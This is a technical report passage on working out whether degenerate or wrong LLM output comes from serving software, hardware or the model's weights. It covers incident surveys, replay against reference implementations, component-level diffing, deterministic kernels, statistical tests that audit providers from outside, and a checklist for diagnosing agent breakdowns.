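Two groups have studied Microsoft's records of incidents in its own services. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) covers severe incidents between June 2020 and February 2024 in services that included hosted GPT models. Poor response quality was the main symptom in 10.7% of them. Microsoft's policy kept the incident counts secret, so outsiders can't tell how many incidents that percentage represents.

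In some incidents, faulty chips processed requests incorrectly and returned gibberish. A survey of software bugs would not find this cause, and users could not distinguish the gibberish from the output of a broken kernel.

The quality category also includes cases in which the model failed to understand a prompt, and the weights may have caused some of those. But Chen and colleagues sorted every incident under infrastructure, configuration, code, operators' mistakes or customers' usage, so again there was no category for the weights. When a customer's usage led to unexpected output, engineers sometimes advised changing the prompt or switching to a stable model, which suggests that the model itself contributed to some of these incidents.

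*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) analyses 156 severe incidents from April to June 2025 and lists each under an HTTP error code, the number a web server returns when a request fails. A server that produces nonsense normally reports success, so records of this kind would rarely include it. Only about five of the 156 incidents involved invalid output from a wrong configuration. In another case, speech models under load produced malformed output that caused errors in the software reading it, and the fault might never have been recorded if a person had been listening instead.

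Automatic monitoring is better at detecting that a server is slow or down than that an answer is bad. In the earlier Microsoft data, people reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% of those in other cloud services. Chen and colleagues note that users often discover invalid output themselves, but also that many of the AI services were still in development or preview.

### What goes unreported

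Users can tell at once that a page of Thai characters is an error, but they usually have nothing to compare a slightly worse answer with. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a classification of failures in systems that use several model providers, describes how two simultaneous requests in the same conversation can cause the software to drop a turn. The model then writes a slightly less coherent reply, which looks like ordinary random variation to anyone who doesn't inspect the history.

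Uneven reporting could have a large effect on a survey. Suppose developers eventually hear about 90% of the bugs that garble text but only 30% of those that lower accuracy. Among the silent errors they analysed, Gu and colleagues labelled about 22 as nonsense or loops and 39 as accuracy regression. Correcting for these made-up rates would raise the counts to about 24 and 130, and degenerate output would fall from 36% of the combined total to 16%. Serving software may therefore cause far more fluent errors than the surveys suggest, even if their counts of garbling bugs are fairly accurate.

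Willison pointed out that people also report faults that don't exist. Someone who has just read about a serving bug may blame it for the next bad answer they get. A count based on complaints could therefore be too high for vague symptoms such as "the model got worse" and too low for subtle errors.

Company postmortems are too rare to correct for this. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it doesn't typically share so much technical detail about its infrastructure. The postmortems that companies do publish probably favour serving faults, because engineers write them about events that begin and end, not about a model that has looped occasionally since its release. The announcements of a new DeepSeek version only briefly mentioned the model's stray character, which probably came from the weights.

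### Why the share changes with the day and the provider

A hypothetical example shows what the surveys leave out. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is affected by a serving fault, and 1 in 20 of those ends in a loop, for 50 loops per million requests. If the model also loops by itself once in 10,000 requests, or 100 times per million, the server causes 50 of every 150 loops, or a third.

In general, if a share f of requests meets a fault, a share g of those loops as a result, and the model alone loops at a rate m, then

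server's share of loops ≈ fg / (fg + m)

The table keeps g at 1 in 20 and changes the other two numbers. The last column is for a model that loops in 4% of its replies, the rate Pipis and colleagues measured for QwQ-32B on competition mathematics.

| Requests that meet a fault | Server's share if the model loops once in 10,000 | Server's share if the model loops in 4% of replies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 33% | 0.1% |
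| 1 in 100 | 83% | 1.2% |
| 16% | 99% | 17% |

A fault rate of 16% is possible, since that share of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to the wrong servers in the worst hour of August 2025. Nothing suggests that those requests looped, so the example uses only the fault rate. On Amazon's Bedrock, misrouting of the same model peaked at 0.18% of requests. For a model that loops once in 10,000 requests, the server would cause 47% of loops at a fault rate of 0.18% and 99% at 16%. Two customers using the same model could therefore correctly reach opposite conclusions about what usually causes its loops.

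The server's share of loops depends as much on the period measured as on the provider. If the fault rate is 16% for one hour and 1 in 1,000 for the rest of a 30-day month, the server causes 38% of that month's loops, compared with about a third in a month without the bad hour. If the rate stays at 16% for a whole day, the server's share rises to 76%, even though the model causes two-thirds of the loops on each of the other 29 days. Users would probably remember the bad day, when many of them complained at once.

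Different symptoms also have different base rates, so the share caused by the server varies by symptom, even for one model on one day. A correctly served model might put a Thai word into an English answer once in a million replies. If a serving fault affects 1 request in 1,000 and inserts a Thai word into 1 in 20 of those replies, the server causes about 98% of the Thai words. A fault at the same rate would cause almost none of the replies in which a model calls itself a disgrace, because serving faults have no particular tendency to produce that sentence.

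### Loops that disappear on another system

Two research projects provide figures for a small part of the question. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) reports on a model with 27 billion weights that was converted to read and write single bytes instead of longer tokens. Loops or whole repeated sentences appeared in 4% to 6% of its answers. Under a looser definition that counted any repeated run of eight units, the figure was 46%, though the two rates are not directly comparable.

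The serving software caused some of the repetition that users saw. A Chinese character takes three bytes, which this model generates in three steps. The software tracked how much text it had sent by counting characters, but the count went wrong partway through a character, so it sent some text twice. When the engineers repeated the request without streaming, so that the reply arrived all at once, the text was clean. They put the rate of this stuttering at 0.2% to 0.5%. If the two rates cover comparable answers, the serving software caused between 3% and 11% of the visible repetition. The proportion would be different for another model, and a doubled character is a much smaller fault than an endless loop.

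*vSkipper* (2026) reports long loops in a language model that others had modified to skip some of its layers and so run faster. The researchers ran the original and modified versions on 500 school mathematics problems in plain PyTorch, without the fast serving software. The original never looped, while the modified version looped on 2.2% of the problems, repeating the line with its answer. The modification caused this difference, since the prompts and the way of running them were the same.

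They also took 143 prompts on which the model had looped under the serving software and reran them in plain PyTorch. The modified version looped on only 29 of them (20.3%). Counting every loop that disappeared as a serving fault would mean blaming the server for the other 114, about 80%.

That conclusion would be wrong if the loops depended on tiny rounding differences, which vary with the order in which the chip adds its numbers. Suppose each of those prompts has a one-in-five chance of looping on any system. Repeating the 143 prompts would then produce about 29 loops, even if the serving software caused no extra ones. The data partly support this explanation. The selected prompts looped ten times as often in plain PyTorch as a comparison group did, so they were risky even without the serving software. Which prompts looped during serving also changed with the load and the software. To find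 out whether the server adds loops, researchers would have to compare loop rates on each system over the same full set of prompts, including those that went well the first time.

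## How to test whether the server or the model is at fault

Engineers can often trace a single broken reply to its cause, even though nobody knows how common each cause is overall. How much they can find out depends on their access to the server, the weights and the original request. These are the main tests, with the strongest first:

| Test | What it needs | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Replay on a reference implementation | The exact tokens, the settings and the weights | Whether a correct server could have produced the reply |
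| Comparison of each component's output | Both programs and a fault that recurs | Which part of the engine is wrong |
| Changing one setting at a time | Control of the server and many prompts | Which setting the fault depends on |
| Statistical comparison of replies | Many replies from the service and from a trusted source | Whether the two differ |
| Sending the prompt again | Ordinary access | Very little |

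All five tests start from the prompt that reached the server, so they can't detect whether the harness had already damaged it, as Claude Code did when it dropped earlier reasoning.

### Replaying a reply up to its first anomaly

In a replay, an engineer gives a reference implementation the exact tokens that came before the first odd one and reads off the probability of every possible next token. The reference can process the prompt and the whole reply in a single pass, as in prefill, and return its probabilities at every position without generating any text. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to check servers and notes that prefill often handles three to five times as many tokens per second as generation.

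The engineer needs the original token IDs because tokenizing the displayed text again may produce different tokens. *AgentReplay* (2026) describes XPerf, a system that records these IDs for coding agents' prompts and replies.

Suppose a Thai character appears in an English answer from a service with a top-p of 0.99, and the reference gives that character a probability of 0.000000001. In a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, all the tokens that are no more likely than this one add up to at most 0.0002. The more likely tokens therefore add up to at least 0.9998, so top-p sampling reaches 0.99 before it gets to the Thai character, and a correct server could not have produced it.

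If the server saved its own probabilities, they narrow the search further. A high probability for the Thai character would mean the logits were already wrong. If the server also recorded 0.000000001, the sampler picked a token it should have discarded.

Suppose a coding agent starts to call itself a disgrace, and the reference, given the same history, assigns this a probability of 0.6. A correct server would produce the self-reproach in about six attempts out of ten, so no server fault is needed to explain it. A fault may still have occurred earlier in the session.

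A single token just outside the top-p set doesn't show that the server is at fault, because rounding can move tokens near the limit in or out. When Karvonen and colleagues replayed text from several correct servers running Llama 3.1 8B, about four or five tokens in 10,000 fell outside the reference's set. They then simulated a faulty sampler that, in 1% of draws, ignored the logits and picked at random from the 32 most likely tokens, and the number outside the set rose to 91 in 10,000. A large number of such tokens therefore suggests a server fault.

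At temperature 0, a correct server always picks the most likely token, so the engineer can look for the first token where the server and the reference differ. In *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) attribute the difference to rounding if the reference gives the two tokens almost the same probability, such as 0.500 and 0.498. If the reference gives the server's token a much lower probability, they treat the difference as evidence of a serving fault. *MarginGate* (2026) supports this rule with its finding that changes caused by batching are rare and mostly occur where the top tokens are nearly tied.

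At higher temperatures, the random draw normally hides small errors, but an engineer who knows the server's random seed can recreate the draw. Many engines add a random number to each logit and pick the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a distribution that ensures each token is picked with the right probability. In the kettle example, "stove" has a logit of 5 and "hob" a logit of 4. If the seed gives them −0.3 and 1.2, the totals are 4.7 and 5.2, so a correct server has to pick "hob".

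If the server returned "stove" instead, its choice fell short by 0.5. On correct servers running Llama 3.1 8B, only about one token in 1,000 fell short by more than 0.15. "Stove" would have looked normal to someone who didn't know the seed. When the seed was known, over 98% of the tokens matched exactly in Karvonen and colleagues' tests, so even fluent errors stand out over a few thousand tokens. However, the provider has to disclose the seed and the sampling method, and the researchers did not test this check with speculative decoding.

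A replay is only as reliable as its reference. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, Hugging Face's Transformers library and vLLM disagreed at least as much as two copies of vLLM did when one used an fp8 KV cache. Neither program was obviously wrong, so it helps to replay some normal replies first to learn how large the ordinary differences are. A reference that reads the same faulty settings file as the server will also reproduce the fault, which could have happened with the loops in GLM-4.7-Flash.

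### Why loops need the whole distribution

A loop can look normal in a replay even when a fault caused it. Because each repetition makes the next more likely, a replay from the middle of a loop shows only that the model continues the text in front of it. The engineer has to go back to the first repetition, when the model could still have moved on. Even there, the reference may consider a repeat fairly likely, while a damaged cache made it much more likely on the server. Here is an invented example:

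| Next step | Reference | Healthy server | Server with a damaged cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the argument | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| Repeat the last sentence | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.90 |
| Anything else | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

A correct server would repeat the sentence more than a quarter of the time, so the repetition doesn't prove that the server is at fault. The fault is visible only in the distributions. One way to compare them is to add up the absolute differences between two columns and halve the total, which gives 0.01 for the healthy server and 0.62 for the damaged one.

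Zhao and colleagues showed in a controlled experiment that a cache fault can cause degenerate output. They gave the same Qwen3-8B weights the same mathematics problems in three conditions, with ten trials of each: alone, alongside an ordinary request, and alongside a request that triggered a KV cache bug. The answers were stable in the first two conditions. With the bug, some answers were fluent but wrong, while in others the model skipped, extended or repeated its reasoning, sometimes in an endless loop. This is more direct evidence that cache faults can cause loops than Z.ai's figures for GLM-5, which combined all the symptoms. It doesn't show how often this happens on live services.

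The comparison requires the faulty server's probabilities, and saving up to 200,000 of them for every token would take a lot of storage. Karvonen and colleagues propose saving a short fingerprint of the model's internal calculations instead. The server multiplies a list of thousands of intermediate numbers by a fixed random matrix, reducing it to perhaps eight numbers. The reference does the same during the replay, and the engineer measures the distance between the two results.

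Fingerprints can differ even when both programs choose the same token, so they are well suited to testing output that loops. With eight numbers per token, about four tokens were enough to tell an fp8 KV cache from a bf16 one on Llama 3.1 8B. A cache that contained another conversation's data would probably be even easier to detect, but the researchers did not test this. Fingerprints can't reveal a fault in the sampler because they are taken before sampling.

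### Finding the faulty component

Once a replay shows that a server's probabilities are wrong, engineers still have to find the mistake among many layers and kernels. Gu and colleagues automated this search with a system called Ekka. It runs the same prompt through the suspect engine and a reference, records the output of each component and looks for where their outputs diverge.

Rounding makes correct programs differ too, and the size of a normal difference varies from one component to the next. Ekka therefore runs the reference twice, once in a low-precision format such as bf16 and once in fp32, and calculates an error ratio:

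R = (distance of the engine's output from the fp32 result) / (distance of the reference's low-precision output from the fp32 result)

The ratio divides the engine's distance from the fp32 result by the distance that rounding alone moves the reference's output. A tiny constant added to the denominator prevents division by zero. Suppose rounding moves the reference's output by 0.02. If the engine's output is 0.021 from the fp32 result, the ratio is about 1, and the engine is about as accurate as a correct low-precision program. If the distance is 0.60, the ratio is 30, which rounding can't explain.

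Ekka uses 1.5 as its limit. In tests on three correctly served models, the median ratio was between 0.86 and 1.09, and 99% of the ratios were below about 1.4. The faulty components were all well above the limit. These are four of them:

| Engine and model | Fault | Symptom | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGLang, Gemma 3 | Wrong size of attention window | Garbage | 3.13 |
| vLLM, Gemma 3 | Window applied to every layer | Fluent wrong answers | 17.00 |
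| SGLang, Qwen 2 | Mistake in running two streams of work at once | Lower accuracy | 143.24 |
| vLLM, Qwen 3 Reranker | Final layer wrongly divided between chips | Lower accuracy | 1,093.75 |

The fault with the most obvious symptom had the smallest ratio, so the ratio can show that a component is wrong but is a poor predictor of how bad the text will look.

An error also distorts everything computed after it, so Ekka looks for the earliest component where the ratio rises and stays high. A single spike usually means that Ekka matched the outputs incorrectly. Matching them is difficult because programs divide the work differently. Transformers, for example, computes the queries, keys and values for attention in three separate components, while vLLM computes them in one. Ekka uses a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to read both programs, pair up their components and write code that lines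 up the outputs.

On 17 real bugs from vLLM and SGLang, Ekka named three suspect components per attempt. The faulty component was among them in 80% of first attempts, and in 88% of cases when Ekka had five attempts. On nine of the bugs, its first-attempt accuracy was 84%, compared with 60% and 48% for two general coding agents. A diagnosis costs only about $30, whereas developers spent months on Gemma 3. Ekka also diagnosed four unsolved bugs, and the engines' developers confirmed all four.

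The 80% applies to bugs that researchers could reproduce on their own machines. They left out 24 of the 36 suitable bugs in their earlier survey, nine of them because the models were too large for their hardware. Ekka needs a correct reference and a difference that recurs, so it is much less useful for concurrency bugs and faulty chips, and it would probably not have found GLM-5's late cache writes. Recording every component's output may also make some bugs disappear, as debugging tools did with Anthropic's top-k bug.

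If every ratio stays near 1 while the bad reply recurs, the engine is computing what the weights specify, so the cause is likely the weights, the prompt or the sampler.

### Changing one setting at a time

For faults that appear only under load, engineers can rerun the same prompts, changing one thing at a time, such as the number format, the batch size, the cache or the host. If a fault disappears with one change and returns when they reverse it, the fault depends on that setting in some way.

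Testing is difficult because replies vary even when nobody changes anything. Thinking Machines asked a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. The most common one appeared only 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included the statement that Feynman was born on 11 May 1918. After that, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and the other eight with "New York City".

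Batching caused the variation, and batch-invariant kernels prevent it by adding numbers in the same order at every batch size. An ordinary attention kernel might divide 1,000 stored keys and values into four pieces of 250 when the chip has spare capacity, and into fewer pieces when it is busy. A batch-invariant kernel always uses the same piece size, such as 256, which gives three full pieces and a last one of 232. With these kernels, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical.

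The kernels remove variation but don't make the calculations more exact, and they slow inference somewhat. In Thinking Machines' tests, 1,000 short requests took 26 seconds on ordinary vLLM and 42 seconds with the faster of two batch-invariant versions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes similar kernels for SGLang, and vLLM has adopted them too. According to *LLM-42* (2026), the kernels also help developers isolate bugs that arise only in certain batches.

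Rane (2026), in *Exact on Paper*, measured how much difference individual settings make. Rane gave a small Qwen3 model 3,380 questions in mathematics, programming and general knowledge, ran it in vLLM at temperature 0, and changed one setting at a time. An answer counts as changed in this table if it went from right to wrong or from wrong to right:

| What changed | Different text | Changed answers | Changed answers with batch-invariant kernels |
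|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, only a restart | 24.6% | 1.38% | 0% |
| Order of the requests | 29.0% | 1.72% | 0% |
| Reuse of cached prompts switched on | 29.6% | 1.62% | 0% |
| At most 16 requests at once instead of 128 | 28.5% | 1.47% | 0% |
| KV cache in fp8 | 54.2% | 3.36% | 3.91% |
| Weights in fp8 | 55.4% | 3.38% | 3.43% |

On one math word problem, the model correctly answered 26 after each restart. When the server reused cached prompts, the text was the same for the first 46% of its length, but the model then added one extra word to a sentence and went on to answer 13. Overall, the cache setting changed no more answers than shuffling the requests did, and it changed none with batch-invariant kernels. An engineer who saw only the two replies to this problem might well have reported a cache bug.

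The fp8 cache changed individual answers but hardly moved average accuracy. In one comparison, it made 63 wrong answers right and 61 right answers wrong. Comparing the answers question by question revealed these changes, which a benchmark score would not have shown.

Rane also found that a single comparison run is not enough. Three runs of the same unchanged server differed from one another on 25 to 62 questions. When the two most similar runs served as the standard, the third failed the test although nothing was wrong with it. Rane recommends using at least three reference runs, or batch-invariant kernels, which eliminate the ordinary variation. Rane tested one small model on one chip and did not count loops or garbled text, so the percentages may not apply to those failures.

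Counts of breakdowns need the same caution. If 40 of 1,000 prompts loop with the cache on and 37 loop with it off, the difference could easily be chance. If only 3 loop with it off, the cache is almost certainly involved.

Some changes also affect more than one thing, as with the fp8 cache in GLM-4.7-Flash and the different hosts of Kimi K2. Batch-invariant mode replaces several kernels at once, so turning it on could make an ordinary kernel bug disappear without identifying it.

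### Comparing services from outside

Most commercial services don't let outsiders see logits or change server settings. Outsiders can still collect many replies and test whether they could have come from the same distribution as replies from a trusted source. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents one of the first such tests for language models.

The test counts the positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same token. Suppose that two replies from the trusted source agree at 30 of 50 positions on average, and so do two replies from the service, but a reply from each agrees at only 24. The test then calculates

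30 + 30 − 2 × 24 = 12

If the sources were the same, the result would be close to zero. To test whether a result of 12 could be due to chance, the researchers can shuffle the replies between the two groups many times and count how often the result is at least that large.

In simulations with 25 prompts and ten replies to each, the test detected coarser number formats and hidden watermarks with a median success rate of 77.4%. Gao and colleagues tried it on 31 commercial versions of four Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than $1 each. The test flagged eleven as different from the weights Meta had released. At the 5% false-alarm rate used in the simulations, chance would account for only one or two of them.

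A test of 250 replies can detect a steady difference, though small ones are hard to detect. It would usually miss a fault that affects one request in 1,000. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) cites a study that found output-based checks unreliable when a provider rounds the weights or substitutes another model for only some requests.

Outsiders can test a service better when its model is open, because they can replay the service's replies on their own copy. They don't need the seed if the temperature is 0. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues sent 2,000 prompts to each of five companies that offered Llama 3.1 8B and replayed about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's results were close to those of a correct bf16 server, and SiliconFlow's matched the fp8 format it advertised. The results from Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more.

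These differences didn't necessarily mean worse answers. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older chat template with a different system prompt, which probably explains much of the gap. *KBF* (2026), which audits services by asking factual questions, treats a failed audit only as evidence that the service differed from the reference service under the conditions tested. A provider could cheat on a temperature-0 test by running the correct model only for requests at that temperature.

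For closed models such as Claude or Gemini, only the companies and any partners that hold the weights can run a replay. Other people can compare a service's current replies with its earlier ones. This may show that something changed, but not whether the change was in the weights, the server or a hidden prompt. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes that providers supply proofs of the calculations they ran. Full cryptographic proofs are still far too slow to produce for every request. One system that Karvonen and colleagues mention needed about 44 minutes per token for a model with 7 billion weights.

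### Sending the prompt again

Users usually start by trying again, but a good second reply hardly helps to tell a server fault from a model fault, because it is likely in either case. If the weights make a model loop in 4% of its replies, the next attempt has a 96% chance of being fine. If a serving fault affects one request in 1,000, the chance is 99.9%.

A second bad reply adds little evidence about whether the server or the model is at fault. The model's weights may make the failure likely, but the second request may also have gone to the same faulty machine or included the first bad reply. Repeating the request many times in new conversations gives a failure rate, which is useful only if someone also measures it for the same model on another serving system.

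### When a server error starts a spiral

A breakdown can have one cause at the start and another later on. Suppose a damaged cache leads a coding agent to edit the wrong file at step 12. The tests keep failing, the agent tries 30 repairs, and at step 43 it calls itself a disgrace. Replaying step 12 on the reference shows that the wrong file name had a probability of one in a million, so the server caused the mistake. Replaying step 43 shows that the self-reproach had a probability of 0.6, so the weights shaped the agent's response to the failures. An engineer who replays only step 43 would wrongly conclude that the server was fine.

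Zhao and colleagues saw a smaller version of this in their experiment. The cache bug sometimes made the model state an answer before doing any reasoning. The model then treated the answer as part of the problem and tried to justify it. The later text followed naturally from the earlier text, so a replay that began after the answer would probably have shown nothing unusual.

To find out how much the first error mattered, an engineer can correct it and have a healthy server continue the session. In the example, this means restoring the right file name at step 12 and running the rest of the session 50 times, then running it another 50 times with the wrong name left in. If 2 of the corrected sessions and 28 of the others end in self-reproach, the server's error set off the spiral. If the numbers are similar, the spiral would probably have happened anyway.

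These continuations have to rerun the agent's tools in a copy of the original project, because the old error messages no longer apply once the agent edits a different file. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) recommends recording every input that could vary, so that the session can be rebuilt up to the point of the change. Even then, hosted models don't replay exactly, so the method also measures how often the replayed actions match the originals. A local model that handled one request at a time with a fixed seed did replay exactly.

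### A checklist for agent breakdowns

Most of these tests are impossible if nobody saved the right data, so the list begins before anything has gone wrong.

1. For every call to the model, log the token numbers of the final prompt and the reply, the sampling settings and the seed. Also log the revision of the weights, the engine version, the number formats, the machine, the batch size and how much of the prompt came from the cache.
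2. Save the probabilities of the 20 or so likeliest tokens at each position, and the number of proposals accepted in speculative decoding, which can serve as an alarm. With a hosted model, save the raw requests and replies, the times, the request numbers and whatever probabilities the service provides.
3. Record every tool result and keep a copy of the files as they were at the start. These logs contain users' conversations, so get permission and limit who can read them.
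4. When an agent breaks down, save the session before anyone retries it.
5. Read the final prompt as the model received it. Look for missing messages, dropped reasoning and wrong template markers.
6. Find the earliest oddity, which may be a wrong file name many steps before the dramatic part.
7. Replay the session on a reference implementation from before that point. For loops, compare the whole distributions at the first repetition.
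8. If the reference disagrees by more than rounding can explain, look for the faulty component, or change one setting at a time over the same prompts. Use at least three runs of the unchanged server for comparison.
9. If the reference agrees, run the session many times from the same point on a healthy server and count the breakdowns.
10. Correct the first error, continue both versions, and report separately what started the breakdown and what kept it going.
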